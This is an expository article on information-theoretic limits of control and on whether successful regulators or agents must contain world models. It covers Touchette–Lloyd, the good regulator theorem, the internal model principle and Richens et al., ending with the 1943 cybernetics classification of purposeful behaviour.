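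A blind player can do little. Suppose the player always submits 11111. The output is 00000 if the computer picked either 00000 or 11111, so it has probability 2/32. The output 11111 never occurs, and the other thirty strings keep their probability of 1/32. The output entropy is

(2/32) × 4 + 30 × (1/32) × 5 = 4.9375 bits,

only slightly below the 5 bits at the start.

The player now sees some of the digits, copies them and fills in the rest with 1s. The last column below gives the theorem's lower bound on the mutual information between string and guess, given the entropy reduction and a blind maximum of 1 bit.

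| Digits seen | Chance of a match | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Information guaranteed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A blind player can remove far more from some starting distributions than from the even one, up to a maximum of 1 bit. If the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, each half the time, a player who always submits 11111 gets 00000 every time and removes 1 bit. No blind player can remove more, because a fixed guess merges only two strings, the guessed one and 00000. Anyone who sees the output is left with at most two possible starting strings, so at most 1 bit is lost.

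The player who sees four digits makes guesses that carry 4 bits of information about the string, but the theorem guarantees only 1.17 of them. To see where the other 2.83 went, it helps to write the entropy reduction exactly instead of as a limit:

ΔH = [H(X|A) − H(Y|A)] + I(X;A) − I(Y;A).

For this player the numbers are 0.06 + 4 − 1.89 = 2.17. The theorem replaces the bracket with its highest possible value, 1 bit, but a guess made after seeing four digits merges two possible strings only when those digits are 0000, which happens one time in sixteen. The difference accounts for 0.94 of the missing bits.

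The other 1.89 bits are the information the output still gives about the guess. For example, if the output is 10110, the player must have submitted 10111 and been wrong. If a controller used its information fully, the result would give no information about its action, much as the result under Ashby's perfect regulator gives no information about the disturbance.

An observer who also recorded the guesses could use H(Y|A) in place of H(Y) and conclude that the player had at least 3.06 bits of information. But that observer could calculate the mutual information between the strings and the guesses directly, so the theorem is useful mainly to an observer who sees only the states before and after.

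That observer can do better by changing the starting distribution. Suppose the computer picks only from the sixteen strings that end in 1. The starting entropy is 4 bits. A player who sees four digits and adds a 1 is now always right, so the output is always 00000 and the reduction is 4 bits. With a blind maximum of 1, the theorem guarantees 3 bits of information. (Strictly, it guarantees them for those sixteen strings, since mutual information depends on the starting distribution as well as on the policy.)

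The remaining gap closes if the game is made harsher, so that a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the thirty-one other strings at random instead of the string it picked. No blind player can then reduce the entropy from any start, so the blind maximum falls to zero. On the sixteen strings that end in 1, the same player again removes 4 bits, and the theorem now guarantees all 4.

### What the blind maximum measures

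The blind maximum is the largest fall in entropy that a controller can achieve without observing anything. If every string led to 00000 whatever the player submitted, the output entropy would be zero, but the blind maximum would be 5 bits, so we could learn nothing about the player from the result. The same is true if one action always produces 00000 and the player always takes it. Someone measuring only the fall in entropy could mistake either case for skilful control.

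An environment can also add entropy that a blind controller cannot remove. In the doubling system from the previous section, it adds exactly one bit per step, so the blind maximum is −1 bit. Holding the uncertainty steady (ΔH = 0) therefore takes at least 1 bit of information per step, which matches the data-rate theorem.

Touchette and Lloyd apply this reasoning to the logistic map, x(n+1) = r x(n)(1 − x(n)), whose values vary chaotically when r is 3.7825. A value exactly at one point, about 0.7355, would stay there, but each step multiplies a small deviation from that point by about 1.8. In their simulation, a controller waited until the value came close to this point and then adjusted r slightly in response to each measured deviation. The value stayed near the point while the control was on, from step 50 to step 150, and became chaotic again as soon as the control stopped. Without measurements,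 every available adjustment would have spread the possible values further apart.

The blind maximum covers every starting distribution because the bound can fail if the maximum is taken over only the actual one. In the harsher guessing game, suppose the computer picks from only four strings, each equally likely, so the starting entropy is 2 bits. A player who sees the string gets 00000 every time and removes 2 bits using 2 bits of information. The best blind player guesses one of the four, is wrong three times out of four, and ends with an output entropy of about 4.53 bits, so ΔH is −2.53. If the theorem used this figure, 2 would have to be at most −2.53 + 2, which is false.

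The reason is in the proof, which compares each pile of runs with a blind policy that starts from that pile's own distribution. In this example every pile contains a single string, so a blind player who starts from that known string can always guess it.

This choice of baseline also affects how to read the claim that a bit of observation reduces entropy by at most one bit. That limit applies to the reduction beyond the blind maximum, which may be far more than a blind policy can achieve from the actual start. In the original guessing game, a player who has seen four digits and is then shown the fifth reduces the output entropy by another 2.83 bits.

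### What one observed bit can unlock

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, Wentworth conjectured that observing *n* bits lets a system perform at most *n* additional bits of optimisation.

He measures optimisation by how many different goals a system could steer towards. Suppose the system receives a randomly chosen goal, then uses the goal and whatever it has observed to choose its actions. The number of bits of optimisation is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome when the system uses the best possible method. A system that can bring about either of two outcomes on request performs 1 bit of optimisation, and one that can bring about any of a thousand performs about 10.

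The conjecture holds in a one-bit example that works like a controlled-NOT gate. The outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a random bit, and 1 if they differ. The system cannot affect the odds of either outcome without observing the bit, but it can choose the outcome if it observes the bit before acting. One bit of observation therefore allows one bit of optimisation.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from commenters. A communication channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender includes a random 50-bit password. Otherwise the receiver gets only 0. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through per use. If the sender has observed the password, all million bits get through. Observing 50 bits therefore increases the amount transmitted by about a million bits, which disproves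 the conjecture.

A single observed bit can also greatly improve an outcome. Suppose a sender transmits a 1,000-bit number through a channel that accepts only even numbers or only odd ones, depending on a coin toss. A sender who sees the coin can transmit 999 bits each time. One who does not will lose half the messages and average about 500 bits, so the observed bit roughly doubles the total. Doubling is not a general limit either, since one observed bit raised the total from 0 to 1 in the earlier example. Wentworth left open the question of how many bits of optimisation one observed bit can add, and *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers "arbitrarily many".

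This does not contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. Suppose the 50-bit password protects a command that wipes a disk holding a million random bits. A policy that reads the password removes a million bits of entropy, while a blind policy that starts from the same position removes almost none. But the theorem's blind maximum also covers starting distributions in which the password is always the same, and from those a blind policy can wipe the disk every time. The blind maximum is therefore a million bits, and because the policy that reads the password uses fifty bits of information, the theorem allows it a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits. Its actual reduction does not exceed the blind maximum, so the theorem does not imply that it used any information.

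### What exceeding the blind maximum shows about a system

If a policy reduces entropy by more than the blind maximum, its actions must depend on the starting state. *Proof Explained* presents this result as a step towards solving the agent structure problem, the question of whether good performance shows that a system has the internal parts of an agent, such as a model of its environment. An observer who knows the dynamics can infer that the actions depend on the starting state without examining the system's internals.

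However, exceeding the blind maximum shows only that the action depends on X, the state before the action. The policy need not observe the result. A heater with an outdoor sensor can exceed the blind maximum through feedforward control alone. The device that acts does not even need a sensor. In the guessing game, a machine that submits whatever is printed on a slip of paper would win every time if somebody who had seen the computer's string printed the slip. The theorem would correctly imply that the guesses depend on the string, but that person observed the string before the machine started.

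Nor does the policy need a model of the environment in any ordinary sense. The controller of the one-bit switch only copies its sensor reading to its action. (The good regulator theorem makes a stronger claim about models.)

Information about the state is also not enough for success, because the action has to suit the rules of the game. Suppose a player in the guessing game sees the whole string and submits its opposite, 10011 for 01100. The guesses carry all 5 bits of information, but they never match, so the entropy does not fall. The player does slightly worse than one who blindly submits 11111.

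Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, measure how much a policy reveals about such rules. Their environment has n states and m possible actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. An observer initially treats all possible dynamics as equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for any non-constant reward then gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the dynamics. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits. This is because there are mⁿ ways to assign an action to each state, and the observer initially has no reason to think any one of them is more likely to be optimal than another. The observer can infer this information from the policy's choices, but that does not show that the system represents the dynamics internally.

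The theorem's main limitation as an account of agency is that entropy does not depend on which outcome occurs. In the one-bit switch, a controller that always produces 1 removes as much entropy as one that always produces 0. Entropy also ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If a room is equally likely to end at 0°C or 40°C, its final temperature has 1 bit of entropy. If it is equally likely to end at 19, 20, 21 or 22°C, the entropy is 2 bits, although anybody living there would prefer this.

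### Expected utility

An obvious remedy is to replace the fall in entropy with a rise in expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, an announcement from Dovetail Research, which studies the mathematics of agents, lists this as a possible project, along with extending the theorem to several time steps.

A commenter on *Proof Explained* pointed out that the direct version fails. The proof can still begin by sorting the runs into piles, and in each pile the gain in expected utility is at most the largest gain that a blind policy can achieve from any start. But expected utility, unlike entropy, is a simple average, so the overall gain is the average of the gains in the piles, and recombining the piles adds no information term. A sighted policy can therefore never gain more than the blind maximum.

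This is true but not useful. Suppose that in the guessing game an output of 00000 is worth 1 and every other output is worth 0. If the computer always picks 11111, a blind player who always submits 11111 gains a full point. If the computer instead picks all strings with equal probability, a player who sees the entire string raises the expected score from 1/32 to 1, a gain of 31/32, which is still below the blind maximum. The commenter called the blind policy "cheating", because the maximum is taken over all starting distributions, including those that leave nothing to find out.

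### Comparing a policy with its own blind version

One way around the problem is to keep the actual starting distribution and compare a policy with a blind version of itself, which takes each action as often as the original does but ignores what it observes. The do-divergence theorem limits how much the two policies' outcomes can differ.

The theorem measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

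D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)),

which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as q becomes a worse guide to outcomes that follow p. If P(Y) is the distribution of outcomes under the original policy and P(Y|do(A)) the distribution under its blind version, then

D(P(Y)‖P(Y|do(A))) ≤ I(A;O),

where O is what the policy observes.

The proof starts from the fact that ignoring variables cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. The divergence between the outcomes is therefore at most the divergence between the full records of observations, actions and outcomes. Observations have the same probabilities in both versions, and so do outcomes given the observation and action. These factors cancel, leaving the average of log₂(P(A|O)/P(A)), which is the mutual information between observation and action.

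For the player who sees four digits, this guarantees about 1.64 bits of information, compared with 1.17 from the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. But to work out what the blind version would achieve, the observer has to know how often the player submits each string.

The standard illustration is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two halves of a gas container. By letting molecules through in only one direction, it gathers all of them on the right. If it opened and closed the door equally often without looking, each molecule would be as likely to end up on the left as on the right. The divergence is then 1 bit per molecule, so the demon's actions must carry at least 1 bit of information per molecule it sorts.

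This theorem limits how far observation can change the outcomes, for better or worse, so it does not show whether a change is an improvement either.

### Aiming at a goal distribution

In August 2026, a member of Dovetail's research fellowship published a result that does include a goal. It has weaker standing than the 2000 and 2004 papers because it is a forum post and its author says the AI models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs.

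The goal is a distribution g over outcomes. It may put all its weight on one outcome, but it does not have to. A good poker player, for example, aims to raise, call and fold in certain proportions with a given hand, since opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. The policy's loss, L(π), is the KL divergence from the goal to the outcomes that the policy actually produces, D(g‖P(Y|x)), averaged over the starting states x. If L* is the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve from the same starting distribution, the result has the form

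L* − L(π) ≤ I(X;A) + correction.

The argument starts from the same comparison as the do-divergence theorem. For each starting state, the difference in loss between a policy and its blind version is the average of log₂(P(y|x)/P_blind(y|x)), with outcomes weighted according to the goal. If the policy meets the goal exactly, the goal and the actual outcomes have the same distribution, so this average is an ordinary KL divergence, which mutual information limits as before, and the correction is zero. If the policy only comes close, the weights differ slightly from the actual outcome probabilities. The correction allows for this difference and shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the goal.

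In the post's main example, someone wants to go out with the right equipment for the weather, and the goal puts all its weight on that outcome. Rain has a 50% chance, and the choices are to take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. The best blind policy is to toss a coin between taking the umbrella and leaving it. This is right half the time in either weather, so its loss is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Always taking the umbrella would have an infinite loss, because it never succeeds on a dry day.

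A policy that always succeeds has no loss, so its choices must carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather. If a policy succeeds 99 percent of the time in either weather, its loss is about 0.014 bits, and a direct calculation shows that it needs at least 0.92 bits of information. The new theorem also guarantees that this policy needs some information, but the Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not. Someone who stays at home every day always fails, so the outcome is completely predictable and the whole bit of uncertainty is removed without looking outside. The 99 percent policy removes only 0.92 bits, which is less than the most a policy can remove without observing the weather.

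The correction matters more for weak policies. Suppose someone chooses correctly 55 percent of the time in either weather and never stays at home. The loss falls by about 0.14 bits, from 1 bit to about 0.86, but the choices carry only about 0.007 bits of information about the weather. Without a correction term, the inequality would be false, because the improvement is nearly twenty times the information.

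The post also gives a procedure for finding L*. It starts from a policy that takes every action equally often and repeatedly adjusts the proportions. The procedure works whenever each outcome in the goal can be reached from every starting state by some action. For a policy that reaches its goal every time, an observer can therefore calculate the minimum information from the goal, the dynamics and the probabilities of the starting states, without recording any actions.

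## Whether error correction needs a model of the environment

A fixed sequence of actions succeeds only if whoever chose it predicted the environment well. Feedback can replace much of that prediction, as it did in the room with the weak furnace.

Error correction still requires some knowledge of the environment. The designer of a thermostat has to know that burning fuel warms the room. If the same thermostat were connected to an air conditioner, it would respond to a cold room by cooling it further. The designer also needs a rough idea of how strongly the room responds, because too high a gain makes the controller overcorrect. This knowledge also helps in predicting the room's current temperature when measurements arrive late.

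According to several theorems, a good controller must contain a model of its environment, but the meaning of "model" differs greatly between them. In the most demanding sense, a model lets its user predict the results of actions that nobody has yet taken.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that regulation requires making a model. They applied this to air traffic control and to the brain, which in their view must model its environment.

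In their setup, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. Each state has a fixed probability. The regulator's policy gives the probability of each response in each state, and the regulator is optimal if no other policy achieves a lower outcome entropy, H(Z). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a function h from states to responses:

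R = h(S).

"Simplest" means free of needless randomness. In a given state, the regulator always responds in the same way.

Ashby's game with three disturbances shows how the proof works. Answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ always gives outcome *a*. Suppose the disturbances are equally likely, and the regulator answers 2 and 3 this way but plays γ against 1 one time in ten. The outcome is then *c* one time in thirty, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.21 bits. If the regulator always plays β against 1, the entropy falls to zero. In general, if a regulator produces two different outcomes from the same state, it can shift some probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one. This makes the outcomes less evenly spread and lowers the entropy, so the original policy was not optimal. If two responses lead to the same outcome, the choice between them does not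 affect the entropy, and the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

This regulator uses feedforward control, responding to the disturbance rather than the result. Conant and Ashby's example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, who can allow for the wind and the bird's angle of flight but cannot correct the shot afterwards. They deliberately chose a case without error-driven regulation, which can never be perfect and which they considered primitive and inferior. They added that the theorem also covers regulators that learn of a disturbance only through the system, though these are models in a weaker sense.

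Even for feedforward control, a function of the state can be much less than a model. Harwood points out in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the function may give the same response to every state. If one response works in every state, a regulator that always gives that response satisfies the theorem without detecting anything. A function that varies with the state still leaves out what the other responses would have done. Someone who knows only the three winning answers in Ashby's game can infer that three cells of the table contain the same outcome, but can't infer anything about the other six.

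In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He proved a version for a regulator that observes only part of the situation and maximises expected utility. If such a regulator has no needless complexity, it responds the same way to any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the state of the system. If a falling barometer and an aching knee both mean a 70 percent chance of rain, it takes an umbrella in both cases or in neither. It therefore behaves as though it calculated the probabilities and then chose its response from them alone. Harwood proved the same for a regulator that minimises entropy, and stressed that both results concern the regulator's behaviour and do not determine its internal structure.

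Wentworth also argued that a regulator does have to build an internal model when it faces an information bottleneck, meaning that it must condense its observations into a small memory before it receives one of many possible goals. It cannot simply store the right action, because that depends on the goal, so it has to store information about the system.

### Does the theorem apply to a thermostat?

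A commenter on Harwood's post asked for a practical example of the original theorem and could not think of one. In the theorem's setup, time does not pass, the regulator gets no information about the outcome, and nothing outside the listed variables affects it. A thermostat keeps a room at whatever temperature the user chooses without modelling or learning anything. The commenter concluded that the theorem does not cover thermostats or the rest of control theory.

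Harwood replied that the theorem describes a toy model, interesting for the study of agents but probably useless for most practical control problems. One could still apply it over time by taking S as the current state and Z as the next state, with the same policy at every step. A regulator that knows the dynamics could predict the outcome, so it would not need to see it. Harwood also argued that reducing entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient. The commenter answered that a bad thermostat could hold a room just as steadily at the wrong temperature.

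Harwood's reply can bring a thermostat into the theorem's setup, but the theorem would then show at most that the furnace's action should depend on the temperature reading, which is already clear from the wiring. The suggestion that the regulator could predict the outcome also assumes it has knowledge that feedback makes unnecessary.

### Integral control and the internal model principle

For systems that run over time, Harwood instead recommended the internal model principle, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham developed in the 1970s. The usual summary is that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *Our Writings*, a list of publications from Dovetail Research, gives this summary but warns that "every word needs a footnote". Integral control shows what kind of model this is.

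Suppose a controller adjusts the furnace once an hour and the room settles completely in between. Let u(t) be the number of degrees by which the furnace warms the room above the outside temperature. The controller follows the rule

u(t+1) = u(t) + k · error(t),

where the error is the target temperature minus the measured one and k is a fixed number. At 0°C outside, with a target of 20°C, u is 20 and the error is zero. The outside temperature then drops to −4°C and stays there. If k is 0.5, the room is four degrees too cold at the next reading, then two, then one, and the error continues to halve while u rises towards 24.

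The controller has no outdoor sensor and does not need to know the furnace's exact strength. If the furnace provides b times the expected warmth, each adjustment multiplies the error by 1 − kb. With k at 0.5, the error shrinks toward zero for any b between 0 and 4. A furnace at half or three times its expected strength would still bring the room to exactly 20°C.

The rule does less well if the disturbance keeps growing. If the outside temperature falls by c degrees every hour, u must rise by c every hour to keep up, which requires k · error = c. The error therefore settles at c/k. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, the room stays two degrees too cold for as long as the fall continues. Raising k reduces the error, but once k reaches 2 the controller overcorrects so much that its errors no longer die away.

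A second running total solves this problem:

u(t+1) = u(t) + v(t) + 0.5 · error(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 · error(t).

Here v settles at 1, the number of degrees by which the heating must increase each hour, and the error disappears.

Once the error is zero, the controller receives no further corrections but must keep producing the right action. If the disturbance is constant, the controller must repeat its last action, so u(t+1) = u(t), and a constant disturbance follows the same equation. If the temperature falls steadily, the controller must increase its action by the same amount every hour, which again matches the disturbance. If the temperature rises and falls every day, the controller needs a component that can oscillate with a period of 24 hours.

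The internal model principle applies to feedback controllers that completely remove the effect of a class of disturbances, even when the properties of the controlled system change slightly. Under this principle, such a controller must contain a mechanism that can generate disturbances of that class.

The integrator is a model of constant disturbances only in this limited sense. The value u = 24 records how much heating the room needs, but nobody could tell from it whether the cause is a frost or an open window, or what closing the window would do. The principle also applies only when the error has to go to zero. If the occupants can tolerate a room that is two degrees too cold, the controller does not need v. If they can tolerate an error of half a degree in a draught, the feedback controller with a loop gain of 9 is enough, and it has no integrator.

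In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that many artificial systems perform tasks with no apparent model, but show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model of its environment. On this view, the model is an observer's interpretation and need not be a separate part of the agent that represents the environment.

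### Adapting to announced changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) derives a much richer model, but requires much more of the agent. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, whose utility depends on the environment. Somebody may change the environment by fixing a variable, adding a constant to it or something similar, perhaps choosing between changes at random. The agent knows what kind of change this is, but cannot practise in the new environment.

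The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility, and that the best policy depends on the environment. In almost all such tasks, the agent's optimal decisions under every possible change determine the full causal network that leads to the utility, including its probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate network, which may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, anyone who has the full causal network can work out the optimal decisions.

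An observer can extract the network by finding where the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella without looking outside, and gains one point if its choice suits the weather. The observer announces that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p, and taking the umbrella is the better choice when this exceeds one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, the observer can conclude that p is 0.2.

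Repeating the test with the air pressure forced low would move the switching point, which would show that pressure affects rain. Forcing a barometer's needle to "storm" would leave the switching point at 0.375, because the needle does not cause the weather.

Most control tasks violate the theorem's first assumption, since a controller's actions change the state it is trying to control. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to such tasks. But the extension does not show that a thermostat has a causal model, because a thermostat is not robust enough. It still works despite draughts and weak furnaces, but if somebody shifts its thermometer's readings by five degrees, it will hold the room at the wrong temperature, even if they announced the change. The theorem also gives no reason to expect a model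 when a single decision is best in every environment.

### Pursuing many goals

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without an explicit internal representation. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues argue that an agent that can pursue many different goals must learn a model of its environment.

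They assume a fully observed environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that do not change over time. The agent follows a deterministic policy based on the history and the current goal. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance.

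Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another particular state. An observer who can set the agent's goals and see its actions can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is 0.3 and n is 101, the limit for a perfect agent is about 0.065. It shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer sequences.

The observer again looks for a switch. Suppose a stuck door opens 30 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The observer gives the robot a goal in which it first raises one arm and then pushes the door ten times. The robot meets the goal if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most r times, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than r times.

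If r is 2, the first option succeeds with probability 0.38, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. If r is 3, the first option succeeds with probability 0.65, so it raises its left. The observer can conclude from this switch that the door opens between about 26 and 36 percent of the time. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, the range narrows to about 29.6 to 30.6 percent.

The test works because the robot has to commit itself before the first push. If it could try the door first, it could estimate the probability then instead of having to know it in advance. Richens and colleagues accept that some learning during the task will be necessary in environments too difficult to model beforehand.

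They also prove that agents concerned only with the next step do not need a model of this kind. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so its choices cannot be used to put limits on any individual probability. Similarly, a thermostat accepts different temperature settings but never has to choose between two long sequences of sub-goals.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem's guarantee therefore did not apply, but the observer could still estimate the probabilities. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

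Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment, provided δ is below one half. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because there is no time limit and the agent can still complete the required sequences by moving at random. Its only real decision is which option to choose at the start, and that depends on P. This result assumes that the goals refer to the actual states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, and all states look the same, the best policy does not depend on P, so an observer cannot recover P.

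These theorems show that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities, but not that the agent uses those probabilities to plan.

### A table instead of a model

A lookup table illustrates this difference because it stores an action for every possible history of observations and predicts nothing. *Our Writings* notes that such tables often come up as a possible counterexample to the idea that agent-like behaviour requires agent-like structure.

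Suppose a heater's sensor distinguishes four temperatures and the heater acts ten times, once after each reading. A table that gives an action for every possible history of readings needs 1,398,100 entries. Of these, 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 are for ten-reading histories, and the rest are for the shorter histories, because the heater also has to act after each of the first nine readings. A fixed sequence needs only ten stored actions.

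The table can reproduce any deterministic policy for those ten steps, including the policy of a controller that plans with a detailed model. If a larger table met the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem, an observer could extract the environment's probabilities from it by setting the same goals. The table is therefore a counterexample to the claim that capable behaviour requires prediction inside the agent. It does not contradict the theorem, which concerns only what an observer can extract from the policy.

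Tables quickly become impractical, since twenty steps would take more than a trillion entries. A program that calculates the actions is usually much shorter than a large table, but it does not need to contain a model. If every entry follows the rule "heat when the latest reading is below the setpoint", the whole table can be replaced by a thermostat with four entries, one for each possible reading.

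Having many goals gives a stronger reason to use a model. The table needs a separate set of entries for each goal, so a thousand goals over ten steps would require about 1.4 billion entries. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of sub-goals, and that even the number of goals offering a choice between just two sequences grows exponentially. A program that stores the environment's probabilities can work out what to do for each goal when it receives it.

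## Purpose defined as correction of errors

In the theorems about agents with many goals, the observer sets a goal and then watches what the agent does. But nobody sets a frog's goals, so an observer who wants to know whether it has any can only look for signs of them. One long-standing idea is that the clearest sign is correction, meaning that something with a goal changes what it does when an obstacle gets in its way.

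*Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter on the history of psychology, quotes at length William James's famous statement of this intuition in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, and Romeo makes for Juliet in as straight a line. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stick to the card. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way round. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water stay trapped under an upturned jar, while a frog swims back down and searches until it finds the rim. James wrote that for Romeo the end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

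James used the contrast between Romeo and the iron filings to separate living things from inanimate objects. In 1943, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, argued that some machines, like Romeo, act with purpose.

### The 1943 classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour, which they defined as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. (Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve.) They ignored the object's internal structure and considered only its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to its input, the outside events that change the object. They divided behaviour four times, each time subdividing only the kind in the second column.

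| What decides the division | Kind they divide further | Kind they set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for its output? | Active: a running cat | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? | Feedback: a machine that steers by a moving light | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
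| Does the behaviour anticipate where the target will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

James's filings drop out at the first step, because the magnet supplies the energy that moves them.

In this classification, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands turn in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition. A gun's user may have a target, but the gun works the same way when fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of its own performance. A torpedo that steers towards its target does have a purpose of its own, which Rosenblueth and colleagues call intrinsic.

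In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow base the idea of purpose on voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order. They suggest that this is why physiologists had failed to reproduce voluntary movement by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, because the current triggers an output without setting a purpose. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, had found a similar separation between goals and movements in rats. His rats learned to swim through a maze for food. When he raised the floor so that they had to wade, they needed only one run to do as well as before.

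"Feedback" can mean that part of a device's output returns to it as input, as in some amplifiers, where the returning signal adds to the original one. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the word for negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour and restrains it from overshooting. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. Teleology had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. A torpedo that steers by sound involves no such backward causation, because it turns in response to the sound reaching it now.

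Predictions can be of different orders. A cat that runs to where a mouse is about to be predicts one path, the mouse's. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting two paths, the target's and the stone's, and using a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. A bloodhound following a trail predicts nothing, because scent gives it information about space but not time.

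### Where the snake belongs

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because reaching a goal requires some signal from the goal at some time. Yet they then describe purposeful behaviour without feedback. A snake's strike is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles in time to change it. They also describe a machine that is set to run into a light but cannot detect light. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) summarises both the rule and the class of behaviour that seems to break it, without mentioning the conflict.

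The words "at some time" may reconcile them. The snake sees the frog before striking, and what it sees determines where it strikes. A signal from the goal therefore directs the behaviour, but it arrives before the movement, not during it. In the terms used earlier for heaters, the strike is feedforward control.

This defends the claim that purposeful behaviour needs a signal from its goal, but not the claim that it needs negative feedback, because a snake in mid-strike does not respond to any error. The snake may turn its head before the strike until the frog is straight in front of it. If that counts as part of the same behaviour, the behaviour does include correction, but the snake is no longer an example of purposeful behaviour without feedback.

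The classification is inconsistent about where an act begins. It classes throwing a stone and shooting with a bow as predictive behaviour, a subdivision of feedback behaviour, although the thrower cannot correct a stone in flight. If aiming counts as part of the throw, it should also count as part of the snake's strike, which is classed as non-feedback behaviour.

The machine that cannot detect light is harder to count as purposeful, because no signal from the light reaches it. A signal did reach the person who set the machine, but if that is enough, a gun that somebody has aimed is purposeful too, and Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that it is.

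These cases are consistent with a weaker principle, that purposeful behaviour must depend on a signal from its goal, either before it begins or while it is under way. The snake and the torpedo satisfy this principle, but the gun and the blind machine do not unless the person who aimed them counts as part of the system.

### The stopped clock

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), objects to nearly every definition in the classification. He notes that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a perfectly still object is "behaving" whenever the things around it move. He also notes that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", and he takes the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they are mutually related in some way.

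This definition makes it very easy for something to have a goal. A clock that breaks down at midnight on New Year's Day has reached a final condition that correlates exactly with an event, and a roulette wheel acquires a final condition if somebody fixes a weight to it. The 1943 paper included the clock and the roulette wheel among its examples of things without a purpose, but the fault and the weight appear to give them one.

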